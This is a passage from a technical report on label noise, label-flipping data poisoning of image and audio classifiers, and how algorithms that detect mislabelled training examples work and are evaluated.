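# Evaluating algorithms that detect mislabelled training data, including data poisoned by an attacker

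## Wrong labels, data poisoning and the algorithms that look for them

Classification is the task of assigning an input to one of a fixed set of categories, or classes. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the example of classifying photographs as "cat" or "dog", but the input can also be a sound recording or an entry in an app store. A program that does this, called a classifier, learns from examples that a person or an automatic process has labelled with a class. Training adjusts the classifier until its answers match those labels as closely as possible, so it learns wrong answers from wrong labels. Wrong labels can be accidental or planted by an attacker, and detection algorithms are designed to find both kinds. Anyone relying on such an algorithm needs to know how well it works, which is difficult to establish.

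### Recorded labels and true labels

CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, is one of the field's standard test datasets. Alex Krizhevsky, who made it with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, divides it into ten classes that do not overlap. The "automobile" class includes sedans, SUVs and similar vehicles, while the "truck" class includes only big trucks. Neither class includes pickup trucks.

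In a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, an annotator can easily mistake a big truck for a car and enter "automobile". The example's recorded label is then "automobile", while its true label is "truck". The training procedure receives only the recorded label.

Here, *x* is the input, *y* is its true label and *ỹ* is its recorded label. The noise rate is the share of training examples for which *ỹ* ≠ *y*. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a noise rate of 3 per cent means 1,500 wrong labels.

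The assumption that every example has a single true label is an idealisation, and it fits some datasets poorly. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-examined the validation images of ImageNet-1k, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. They judge about 12 per cent of the original labels incorrect. They also find that 33.3 per cent of the images have several valid labels and that 3.8 per cent show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One picture labelled "barbershop" does show a barbershop, but also a television, a vase and a wall clock. If an algorithm flagged this label, scoring it as right or wrong would not be useful. CIFAR-10 mostly avoids this problem because its classes are mutually exclusive, which is part of its appeal for testing.

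### Kinds of label noise

Two datasets with the same noise rate can contain very different mistakes. A fuller description needs the noise transition probability:

*T*ᵢⱼ(*x*) = P(*ỹ* = *j* | *y* = *i*, *x*)

This is the chance that an example with input *x* and true class *i* receives the recorded label *j*. The truck photograph has ten such chances, one for each class, and they sum to one. Because the formula includes *x*, a blurred truck can be more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one. In many experiments, researchers drop *x* and assume that the chances depend only on the true class, so the chances fit in a table with one row and one column per class.

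Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly over that table. With a noise rate ε and *K* classes, the true label is kept with probability 1 − ε, and each of the other labels replaces it with probability ε/(*K* − 1). At a noise rate of 18 per cent, a CIFAR-10 truck is labelled "automobile" 2 per cent of the time and "frog" equally often. Some researchers instead redraw the label from all the classes, including the true one. A nominal rate of 20 per cent then makes only 18 per cent of the labels wrong in a ten-class dataset, so noise rates from different experiments are not always comparable.

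Pairflip noise sends every error in a class to one fixed other class. *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) presents it as a simulation of annotators who confuse only very similar classes. But a common recipe moves each class to the next one on the list, so the paired classes can be very different. In CIFAR-10's order, trucks become airplanes and automobiles become birds. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, use pairflip noise together with symmetric noise, which scatters errors across all classes, because the two are opposite extremes.

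Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured human annotation error in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. They paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel all of CIFAR-10's training images, with three workers per image, and compared the results with the original labels. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18 per cent of the time. Taking a majority vote of the three lowered the error rate to 9.03 per cent. When the researchers instead kept a wrong label wherever at least one worker had supplied one, the rate rose to 40.21 per cent. The images and workers were the same throughout, so the measured rate of human error depends heavily on how a project combines its annotations.

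Workers also confused trucks and automobiles far more often than other pairs, at rates of roughly 25 to 30 per cent, and leaned towards "automobile". Most of the remaining errors resembled symmetric noise at a low rate. Wei and colleagues further found that the chance of an error varied between images of the same class, which is why the formula keeps *x*.

Statisticians have a parallel set of terms for labels: noisy completely at random, noisy at random, and noisy not at random. These terms cause confusion because their definitions vary. In the older usage, "noisy not at random" covers any error whose probability depends on the example's features, as with the blurred truck. Diochnos calls such errors "noisy at random" and reserves "not at random" for corruption that an adversary may choose.

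### Class imbalance

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class, but classes in working datasets are seldom equal in size. This inequality is called class imbalance. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026), for example, uses about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne, of which 84.4 per cent are cars and 2.7 per cent trucks. One common measure of imbalance, used in *Dual-granularity Sinkhorn Distillation for Enhanced Learning from Long-tailed Noisy Data* (2025), is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. For the Melbourne recordings, with some 8,100 cars and 220 bicycles, the ratio is about 37. *A statistical approach to quality evaluation of AI mislabel detection algorithm* (Lian, Xie and colleagues, 2025) keeps more detail by listing every class's share of the data.

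Class imbalance matters because the same number of errors makes up a larger share of a small class than of a large one. Suppose that 1 per cent of the Melbourne cars, 81 clips, were labelled as trucks. The dataset has only about 260 real trucks, so nearly a quarter of the clips labelled "truck" would be cars, while the overall noise rate would stay below 1 per cent. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning*, observe that annotators are more likely to make the opposite error, putting rare-class examples into common classes, which makes the rare classes even rarer.

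### Accident and attack

Accidental errors come from tired or inexpert annotators, ambiguous inputs, failing sensors and faulty software. They can also arise without anyone making a mistake. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) studies 870,514 apps whose labels record only whether the app was still in the store at a second observation. The labels are accurate about that, but unreliable for their purpose, which is to train a model that predicts enforcement of store policy. A harmless game is labelled "removed" if its developer loses interest and withdraws it, just as it would be for violating policy, and a spam app is labelled "stable" if Google has not yet caught it.

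NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. In label flipping, one form of poisoning, the attacker changes only the labels. Diochnos distinguishes poisoning from noise in two ways. A poisoner chooses which examples to corrupt, whereas under noise, chance determines which examples can be corrupted. A poisoner can also make at most a fixed number of changes, set in advance.

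NIST distinguishes poisoning attacks by their aim. An availability attack degrades the classifier's overall performance until it is useless. A targeted attack changes the classifier's answers on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor attack makes the classifier give the attacker's chosen class whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and otherwise leaves its behaviour looking normal.

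A label flipped by an attacker can look just like an honest mistake. The attacker Dahme considers can edit the annotation files, perhaps as an insider or through a compromised labelling company, and relabels truck recordings as cars without changing the audio. CIFAR-10's annotators also confuse trucks and cars, but by accident, in its small pictures. A single record doesn't show whether its wrong label was deliberate, so any sign of an attack must lie in which examples are mislabelled and how they relate to the rest of the data.

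Any test of a detector against an attack therefore rests on assumptions about what the attacker and the defender know and control. Attackers range from "white-box", with full knowledge of the training data and the model, to "black-box", with little or none. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) sets out these assumptions for a backdoor planted through labels alone. The attacker may change 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels but cannot alter any image. The attacker also knows the trigger and can train models on the training images beforehand. The defender sees the images and the recorded labels, but has no trusted subset to compare them with and doesn't know whether an attack has happened, which classes the attacker chose or what the trigger is. The defender may use a publicly available image model that has never seen these labels, and may delete suspicious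 examples only once, before training.

Requiring a detector to work without being told how many labels the attacker changed is demanding but sensible. Some methods need this number, but no real defender knows it, so a test that supplies it measures performance on an easier problem.

### Scores, thresholds and flagged examples

Detectors use quite different methods but share a general form, which Pickler and colleagues describe. A detector takes the whole dataset, including the recorded labels, and computes a score *S*ᵢ for each example *i*. A higher score means the label is more suspect. The detector then flags every example with *S*ᵢ ≥ τ, where the user sets the threshold τ. The truck photograph labelled "automobile" might score high because a classifier keeps predicting "truck" for it during training, or because the photographs most similar to it are labelled "truck".

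Lowering τ catches more wrong labels but raises more false alarms. Users often find it easier to fix a budget, the share of the dataset they are willing to flag, and flag the highest-scoring examples up to that limit. They can apply the budget to the whole dataset or class by class, and this choice can matter as much as the score itself. Dey and Islam gave one detector a budget of 2,728 deletions across all of CIFAR-10 after an attack that labelled dogs as cats. The detector made 2,372 of those deletions outside the class that held nearly all the planted labels, and found only 23.3 per cent of the planted labels. With the same number of deletions confined to that class, it found 80.5 per cent. This detector's scores are comparable only within a class, so a single cutoff across all ten classes led it to delete mostly examples from the other nine.

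A flagged example may be labelled correctly, so somebody still has to decide what to do with it. The simplest option is to delete it. Deletion discards some correct labels along with the wrong ones, but Pickler and colleagues note that it can be worthwhile even when detection is imperfect, because wrong labels often do more harm than the extra data does good. Deletion is riskier for a class with 260 examples than for one with 8,100.

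Relabelling keeps the example and replaces its label. An expert who looks again at the truck photograph can restore the label "truck", but this takes the expert's time. An automatic rule takes less effort but may introduce a new error. The user can also keep the photograph and drop its label. Semi-supervised methods learn from labelled and unlabelled inputs together, so they can still learn something from the photograph.

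### Why assessment is hard

In ordinary use, nobody knows which labels are wrong. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues ran three detectors on their Google Play data, and 7,598 apps were flagged by all three. Nobody can count how many of those apps are really mislabelled, because the dataset contains no verified reason for any removal. The lack of trusted labels also makes the detectors hard to set up. One of them needs the user to state in advance what proportion of the apps is anomalous. The researchers could not estimate this, so they had to report results for five values between 1 and 20 per cent.

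Checking flagged examples by hand shows how many of the flags were right, but not how many errors the detector missed. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used a detector to pick out 275 suspect labels among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of them as errors, or 0.54 per cent of the test set. That figure is better read as a minimum, because the detector may have missed other errors.

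Testing a detector requires data in which the wrong labels are already known. The usual method is to start with trusted labels, corrupt a chosen share of them, and see whether the detector finds the changes. The experimenter then knows exactly which labels were changed and can set any noise rate or pattern, but the errors are only as realistic as the method used to generate them. Wei and colleagues compared training methods on human and synthetic errors and found consistent gaps in performance, which is a reason to doubt that results on synthetic errors carry over to human ones. Their relabelled version of CIFAR-10 contains real human errors, which can be identified by comparison with the original labels. People also produced the original labels, however, and the experience with ImageNet suggests some caution about treating any such labels as final.

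The test also has to cover the classifier trained on the cleaned data, because the purpose of cleaning is to improve that classifier. Lian and colleagues therefore assess both detection accuracy and prediction accuracy. Detection accuracy broadly means how well a detector separates wrong labels from right ones, and they measure it as the percentage of mislabelled cases that the detector correctly identifies. Prediction accuracy is the share of correctly labelled test examples that the trained classifier gets right.

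## How wrong labels damage a classifier

Because a classifier learns from many examples at once, it can learn the right answer despite some wrong labels when most labels for similar inputs are right. How much accuracy it loses depends on where the errors fall, how much data there is and how training proceeds. Symmetric noise is the easiest case to analyse, because in principle it need not reduce accuracy.

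### Symmetric noise and the most likely class

Some inputs are ambiguous even to a perfect classifier. Suppose 70 per cent of the photographs resembling one blurred picture show trucks, 20 per cent show automobiles and the rest show other things. The best answer is "truck", the most likely class.

Let *p* be the true probability of a class for a given input, *K* the number of classes and *r* the noise rate. A recorded label can name that class for two reasons. Either the true label was that class and survived, which has probability (1 − *r*)*p*, or the true label was another class and the noise happened to replace it with this one, which has probability (1 − *p*) × *r*/(*K* − 1). The probability *q* that the recorded label names the class is the sum:

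*q* = (1 − *r*)*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1)

With ten classes and a noise rate of 40 per cent, "truck" drops from 70 to 43.3 per cent and "automobile" from 20 to 15.6 per cent. The lead has shrunk, but "truck" is still ahead. Rearranging the formula shows why:

*q* = *p* × (1 − *Kr*/(*K* − 1)) + *r*/(*K* − 1)

Each class's probability is multiplied by the same number and increased by the same constant, so the order of the classes cannot change while the multiplier is positive. The multiplier is positive when *r* is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 50 per cent for two classes, 90 per cent for ten and 99.9 per cent for a thousand. When *r* equals this limit, every class has probability 1/*K* and the labels carry no information.

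Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues call this limit the tipping point in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022). *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves that, given unlimited data, neural networks can approach the best possible accuracy when trained with symmetric label noise up to that point.

Training tries to minimise a penalty called the loss function. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that if the penalties for all *K* possible labels always add up to the same total, symmetric noise below the limit does not change the best solution. Counting mistakes meets this condition, because any answer is wrong for exactly *K* − 1 of the *K* labels. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, does not. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization*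 (2025) proves the same tolerance for another family of training objectives.

### Finite data

These results describe probabilities, but a classifier is trained on only a sample. Suppose a two-class problem has 20 per cent noise, and the classifier assigns a clear-cut input the majority label among similar training examples. With five such examples, the chance that most have wrong labels is about 6 per cent. With 25, it is about 0.04 per cent. At 40 per cent noise, these chances rise to about 32 and 15 per cent. Noise well below the tipping point can therefore still do harm where examples are scarce.

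Diochnos gives the general formula for two classes. At a noise rate of *r*, a candidate classifier that is wrong on a share *e* of the true labels disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate *r* + *e*(1 − 2*r*). The better of two candidates therefore still disagrees less with the noisy labels, but by a smaller margin. When the noise rate is 40 per cent, candidates with true error rates of 2 and 10 per cent have disagreement rates of 40.4 and 42 per cent. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 1.6, so telling the candidates apart takes far more data. In a theorem of Angluin and Laird that Diochnos presents, the number of examples sufficient for learning grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2*r*)². This is 2.8 times as many examples as with clean data at 20 per cent noise, 25 times as many at 40 per cent and 100 times as many at 45 per cent.

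Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured how much accuracy classifiers lose when some training labels are wrong. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), which both contain small greyscale images in ten classes. They sampled 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each, keeping the classes in proportion. They then gave 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the training images a randomly chosen wrong label, retrained three kinds of classifier and measured accuracy on the untouched test images. The classifiers were logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which both score each class by a weighted sum of pixel values, and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees.

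| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy with no added errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 85.90% | 83.00% |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.00% | 81.25% | 80.45% | 79.05% |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.40% | 94.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 81.05% | 79.75% | 77.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.65% | 71.50% | 70.05% | 70.65% |
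| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55% | 83.85% | 83.95% | 84.35% |

On MNIST with 20 per cent of labels wrong, logistic regression lost about 7 points, the linear SVM about 5 and the random forest less than 1. On Fashion-MNIST, the SVM lost the most, and it did worse with 10 per cent of labels wrong than with 20. That difference is only 12 test images, and every run used the same random seed, so it is not good evidence that the SVM recovers as noise increases. The gap between the linear classifiers and the random forest is much larger and appears on both datasets.

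With ten classes the tipping point is 90 per cent, so the formula does not explain the 7-point drop at 20 per cent noise. The likely causes are the small sample and the choice of classifier. Logistic regression on these images has 7,850 adjustable weights for 8,000 training examples, so it can easily fit individual wrong labels. In a random forest, the trees' separate mistakes partly cancel out when they vote. Khan and Abusaqer did not test this explanation, but their results show that the same label errors can substantially harm one classifier while barely affecting another.

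### Memorisation

Large neural networks can memorise nearly every label they are given, including the wrong ones. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) tracked this memorisation in a network with 669,706 adjustable weights, about 11 for each of MNIST's 60,000 training images. They trained it for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. After each epoch they computed the memorised fraction, the share of mislabelled training examples for which the network outputs the wrong recorded label.

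Baygorrea and Gomes note that networks trained on partly wrong labels often learn the patterns that the correct labels share first, and increasingly fit the wrong labels as training goes on. The usual explanation is that correct labels reinforce one another. Thousands of pictures of a seven labelled "7" all push the weights in a similar direction, whereas scattered wrong labels push them in many directions and have little effect at first. Once the network fits most of the correct labels, the wrong ones account for most of the remaining loss. The network fits them by making exceptions for particular images, and it then misclassifies new images that resemble those exceptions.

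Stopping training early can avoid much of this damage. Baygorrea and Gomes tried a rule that stops training when a measure of the complexity of the network's predictions peaks. Across noise rates from 20 to 80 per cent, it lost on average 16.3 points less accuracy than the better of two simple alternatives, training to the end or stopping once the training loss levelled off. The rule did worse than established stopping rules at high noise rates, so the figure is better evidence that training too long reduces accuracy than that this particular rule works well.

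Networks do not always learn correct labels before wrong ones, and memorising wrong labels does not always do much damage. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks learning arithmetic fitted the wrong labels first when every update used the whole training set. A three-layer network on MNIST showed a similar order. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026), five network designs fitted all the random labels attached to pictures of cats and dogs, yet their test error stayed close to its lowest value. Some of the deeper networks reached their lowest test error after memorisation was complete. A high fraction of memorised wrong labels is therefore a warning sign, but it does not measure the loss of accuracy.

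### Beyond the tipping point

Above the limit of (*K* − 1)/*K*, the multiplier in the formula turns negative and the order of the classes reverses, so the true class becomes the least likely label. Baygorrea and Gomes tested the extreme case, replacing every MNIST training label with a random wrong one. Accuracy on the test images fell to 0.5 per cent, far below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The network had in effect learned which digit each picture did not show, so its predictions still carried information about the true class.

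In *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, Karr and Ruane (2026) also covered very high noise rates, using DNA instead of images. Their classifiers assign short DNA fragments, called reads, to one of three viruses: an adenovirus, SARS-CoV-2 or the earlier SARS coronavirus. They trained the classifiers on 5,869 simulated reads, split almost evenly between the viruses, and used 6,000 more for validation. They changed the labels of randomly selected training reads, raising the probability of a change in steps from 0 to 0.95, and retrained the classifiers at each step.

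The results differed sharply by type of classifier. The predictions of the partition model, a single decision tree, were largely insensitive to mislabelling. Those of the random forest began to diverge at a mislabelling probability of about 0.75. SARS disappeared from the neural network's predictions at much lower probabilities, and the network's output twice swung between adenovirus and SARS-CoV-2. Karr and Ruane could not explain this erratic behaviour, though the network was very small, with one hidden neuron per layer.

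The decision tree's stability does not show that it stayed accurate, because these results measure only how many reads each classifier assigned to each virus. With three classes of equal size, a classifier could assign a third of the reads to each virus and still get most of them wrong. If the changed labels were spread evenly over the other two viruses, the tipping point would be 67 per cent of labels changed. Beyond that point, a tree that followed its labels would misclassify most reads with no visible change in the totals.

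In a further experiment, Karr and Ruane mislabelled some reads and altered the DNA bases of others. Mislabelling reads appeared to reduce agreement between the classifiers more than altering bases did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Errors that favour one class

Pairflip noise makes a wrong label the most likely one at a much lower noise rate than symmetric noise does. If it relabels trucks as "airplane" at rate *r*, a photograph that is unmistakably a truck is labelled "truck" with probability 1 − *r* and "airplane" with probability *r*. When *r* is above 50 per cent, "airplane" is the more likely label, however many other classes there are. Symmetric noise at 60 per cent would leave "truck" at 40 per cent and each of the nine wrong classes below 7 per cent.

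Label noise can change the most likely label of an ambiguous input at a lower noise rate than it would for a clear one. Suppose a photograph has a 70 per cent chance of being a truck and a 30 per cent chance of being an automobile, and the noise mislabels trucks as "automobile" and automobiles as "bird" at the same rate. "Automobile" becomes the most likely label once that rate exceeds about 36 per cent.

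Between these extremes, the limit depends on how many wrong classes share the errors. If a clear-cut class loses labels evenly to *s* others, it keeps its lead while *r* is below *s*/(*s* + 1). Oyen and colleagues tested this dependence on CIFAR-10 by sending errors to one, two or five visually similar classes. They trained networks with several methods meant to limit the harm, including CleanLab, which removes suspected errors before training. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test images was as follows:

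| Noise rate | One wrong class (limit 50%) | Two wrong classes (limit 67%) | Five wrong classes (limit 83%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88.4% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| 40% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| 60% | 21.7% | 73.1% | 81.7% |
| 80% | 4.5% | 8.0% | 50.7% |

Accuracy collapses roughly where the formula predicts. At a noise rate of 60 per cent, accuracy is 82 per cent if the wrong labels are spread over five classes and 22 per cent if they are all in one. Removing suspected errors did not restore accuracy once most of a class's examples had the same wrong label.

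### Errors concentrated in one region

So far, every example in a class has had the same chance of being mislabelled. When that chance varies between examples, even a very low overall noise rate can make a wrong label the most common one in part of the data.

Suppose that 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are trucks seen from the front, and that annotators labelled 1,000 of them "automobile". All the other labels are correct. The noise rate is 2 per cent, but two thirds of the front-view trucks have the wrong label. A classifier that learns the majority label for each kind of image will call new front-view trucks automobiles. If the test set has the same mix of images, the classifier will get 3 per cent of all images and 30 per cent of the trucks wrong. Collecting more data in the same way would not help, because two thirds of the new front-view trucks would also be mislabelled.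 If the same 1,000 errors were scattered symmetrically over the whole dataset, the correct label would have an overwhelming majority for every kind of image.

Oyen and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation with points on a plane, divided into up to ten classes. The most harmful errors were mainly in the points furthest from any class boundary, with each mislabelled point given its most plausible wrong class. These errors reduced accuracy significantly at noise rates of only 10 and 20 per cent. The damage came from which points were mislabelled, since the results were statistically indistinguishable from ordinary class-dependent noise when every point was equally likely to be mislabelled and only the choice of wrong class depended on its position.

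This worst case is somewhat artificial, since people tend to mislabel ambiguous examples rather than obvious ones. The effect was milder on CIFAR-10, where Oyen and colleagues based the errors on visual similarity. With 40 per cent noise and two possible wrong classes, CleanLab's accuracy was 84.3 per cent when the errors depended on the individual image and 86.3 per cent when they depended only on its class.

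### When learning remains possible

Theoretical guarantees for two-class problems also distinguish between overall and local error rates. Diochnos describes Massart noise, in which the chance of a wrong label can vary between inputs but must always stay below a fixed bound under 50 per cent, so the correct label is the more likely one for every input. Under Tsybakov noise, the chance can come arbitrarily close to 50 per cent, provided that such inputs are rare enough. The front-view trucks violate both conditions, even though the overall noise rate is only 2 per cent.

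Learning from labels flipped by an adversary can be no harder than learning from labels flipped at random. Suppose examples are selected at random, at a rate below 50 per cent, and an adversary chooses whether to flip the label of each one selected. Diochnos presents a proof by Sloan that this requires no more examples than are sufficient for random noise. Each time the adversary leaves a label alone, the correct classifier disagrees with one fewer label, and a bad classifier's disagreements fall by at most one. The adversary's strongest option is therefore to flip every available label, which produces random noise.

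Wrong labels have a different effect when an attacker can choose which examples to mislabel. Diochnos describes a case where the inputs are strings of zeros and ones and the true label depends only on the number of ones. The attacker picks groups of strings that together make up a little over 10 per cent of the data, and flips just over half the labels in each group. Any method that minimises disagreements with the training labels then gets all of those groups wrong. Mislabelling slightly more than 5 per cent of the data is therefore enough to cause an error rate of at least 10 per cent, and a larger sample makes the attack more reliable.

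The limits are stricter if the adversary can replace the inputs as well as the labels. Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε for every distribution of data once the adversary controls a share ε/(1 + ε) of the examples. For a target of 5 per cent error, that share is about 4.8 per cent. The adversary can choose a rare input on which two candidate rules disagree and make it appear equally often with each label, so that the data look the same whichever rule is true.

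These guarantees also assume that a learner can find the classifier with the fewest disagreements, which may be impractical. Diochnos shows that this search is NP-hard even for simple rules that require certain features to be present, which means that no efficient method is known. Other algorithms can learn the same rules efficiently from randomly mislabelled data.

The proportion of wrong labels does not by itself predict the damage. A dataset with 2 per cent of its labels wrong can cause a classifier to get a whole group of inputs wrong, while one with 40 per cent wrong may still produce an accurate classifier if the errors are scattered and there are many examples. Overall accuracy also may not reflect the harm, particularly when an attacker has targeted only a few inputs.

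## How detection algorithms decide that a label is suspect

A detector needs evidence of an example's true class other than the recorded label. If there are no trusted labels, this evidence has to come from the other examples, some of which are also mislabelled. It can be a classifier's predictions, the labels of similar examples, or how the example would change a trained network. Each method fails when labelling errors corrupt the evidence it uses.

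### Filtering with several classifiers

In 1972 Wilson proposed discarding any example whose recorded label disagreed with a vote of its three nearest neighbours. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, which first appeared in 1999, Brodley and Friedl (2011) extended this kind of filtering to any set of classifiers. They divide the training data into four parts, train a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear classifier on three parts, and use them to predict the labels in the fourth. They repeat this until each part has been left out once, so that every example has three predictions from classifiers that were not trained on it.

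A majority filter removes an example if at least two of three classifiers' predictions differ from its recorded label, while a consensus filter requires all three to differ. Suppose each classifier wrongly rejects 20 per cent of correct labels and wrongly accepts 20 per cent of incorrect ones, and the classifiers' mistakes are independent. The majority filter then makes each kind of mistake about 10 per cent of the time. The consensus filter rejects under 1 per cent of correct labels but misses about 49 per cent of incorrect ones. Brodley and Friedl therefore recommend consensus when data are scarce and majority voting when they are plentiful.

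This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the classifiers err independently. If all three go wrong on the same examples, the vote is no better than a single classifier. This can happen with systematic labelling errors, which all three may learn as if they were a genuine pattern. It can also happen with correctly labelled but unusual examples, which Brodley and Friedl call exceptions. The consensus filter gives exceptions some protection, because it keeps an example if at least one of the three classifiers gets it right.

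### Scores from a model's predictions

Most later detectors replace the yes-or-no vote with a score. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) describes these detectors as measurements taken on a trained model. It points out that they share a usually unstated assumption that wrong labels are harder for a suitable model to learn than right ones. Pickler and colleagues divide the design of such a score into three choices: how to measure disagreement between a prediction and a label, how to combine measurements from different stages of training, and whether to include the example being scored in the model's training data.

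**Measuring disagreement.** For each image, a neural network computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total. If *z*(*k*) is the logit for class *k* and *p*(*k*) its probability, two common measures of disagreement with the recorded label *ỹ* are:

Cross-entropy loss = −log *p*(*ỹ*)

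Logit margin = (largest *z*(*k*) among the other classes) − *z*(*ỹ*)

The loss is high when the model gives the recorded label a low probability. The margin is positive when another class has a higher logit than the recorded one, and negative when the recorded class is the model's prediction.

Loss and margin can rank examples differently. Suppose a model gives the recorded label a probability of 30 per cent for each of two images, so that both have a loss of 1.20. For the first image, the model gives the remaining 70 per cent to "truck", and the margin is 0.85. For the second, it spreads the 70 per cent evenly over nine other classes, and the margin is −1.35. The margin, unlike the loss, therefore distinguishes a prediction that contradicts the label from one that is merely uncertain.

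**Combining measurements.** The table below shows invented values for a photograph of a truck whose recorded label is "automobile". Training lasts four epochs, and the logits of the other eight classes are low enough to ignore.

| Epoch | "Truck" logit | "Automobile" logit | Logit margin | Probability of "automobile" | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4.7% | 3.05 |
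| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1.8% | 4.02 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 26.9% | 1.31 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | −4 | 98.2% | 0.02 |

By the fourth epoch, the network has memorised the wrong label. A detector that uses only this last epoch gets a margin of −4 and a loss close to zero, so the label looks correct. The average margin over all four epochs is 1.0, and the average loss is 2.10.

An unusual automobile with a correct label might have margins of 1, 0, −2 and −4. Its score at the last epoch is the same as the mislabelled truck's, but its average margin is −1.25. Averaging works here because the network takes longer to fit the truck's wrong label than the unusual automobile's correct one.

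A method can also average the probabilities first and then compute the disagreement. The truck's probabilities average 33 per cent for "automobile" and 67 per cent for "truck", which gives a margin of 0.71. Other methods in Pickler and colleagues' survey count epochs. Wrong Event counts the epochs in which the prediction differs from the recorded label, which is three for this truck. Late Stopping counts the epochs the network takes to predict the recorded label, which is four here.

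*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the average logit margin as a detection score. If a picture of a bird is labelled "dog", training on it raises its "dog" logit, while training on correctly labelled birds raises the picture's "bird" logit. As long as the second effect is stronger, the margin shows that the label is suspect. The paper subtracts in the opposite order from this report, so there a low value is suspicious.

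Pleiss and colleagues also provide a way to set the threshold. A threshold of zero can flag many correct labels. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, up to 40 per cent of the correctly labelled examples had an average margin below zero when 40 per cent of all labels were wrong. Pleiss and colleagues instead move a random sample of training examples into an invented extra class. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and ten classes, the sample would be about 4,545 images, or one eleventh of the data. Every label in the invented class is wrong, whereas moving images into an existing class might accidentally correct some errors. The network can fit the invented class only by memorising it, so its examples show how mislabelled data behave during training. The threshold is the value that would flag 99 per cent of these examples.

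With longer training, the network would memorise the wrong labels, so the procedure stops before the first scheduled reduction in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. It then runs again with a different sample in the invented class, so that it can also score the images in the first sample.

All these scores can come from a single network trained on the whole dataset, including the examples being checked. This takes only one training run, but the network has time to memorise the labels it is checking. Brodley and Friedl instead split the data into parts and score each part with a model trained on the others, which cannot have memorised the labels it checks. This requires a training run for each part, and each model learns from less data.

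Leaving out the example does not help if similar examples have the same wrong label. In the earlier example of 1,500 front-view trucks, annotators labelled 1,000 of them "automobile". A model trained on other front-view trucks would give "automobile" a probability of about two thirds and "truck" about one third. The margin is −0.69 for each mislabelled truck and 0.69 for each correctly labelled one. A detector with a threshold of zero would flag the 500 correct labels and miss all 1,000 errors.

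Prediction scores should also fail when a model does not learn correct labels before wrong ones, since averaging over training depends on that order. George and colleagues add that the model must be able to find regularities in the data, which it may not do if there is too much noise or the model is unsuited to the task. Rare examples are also hard to judge, because when there are only a few similar examples and their labels differ, the data alone cannot show whether one label is wrong or the true classes are mixed.

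### Confident learning

A fixed cutoff on a prediction score can treat classes unequally, because models are often more confident about some classes than others. Confident learning instead gives each class its own threshold. It also estimates, for each pair of classes, how many examples of one are mislabelled as the other. It needs only the recorded labels and, for each example, a predicted probability for every class from a model that was not trained on that example. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019), which developed the approach into a general method, obtains these probabilities by four-fold cross-validation.

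**Class thresholds.** The threshold *t*(*j*) is the average probability the model gives to class *j* over all the examples labelled *j*. If the model gives "automobile" an average probability of 0.8 for images labelled "automobile", then *t*(automobile) is 0.8. For "truck", where the model is less confident, the threshold might be 0.4.

**The count matrix.** The method then finds the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. Suppose the mislabelled truck has probabilities of 50 per cent for "automobile" and 45 per cent for "truck". Only "truck" reaches its threshold, because 45 per cent is high for a truck and 50 per cent is low for an automobile. The method therefore counts the image as labelled "automobile" but probably a truck, even though the most probable class agrees with the wrong label. If several classes reach their thresholds, the method chooses the most probable of them,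 and if none does, it leaves the example out of the count.

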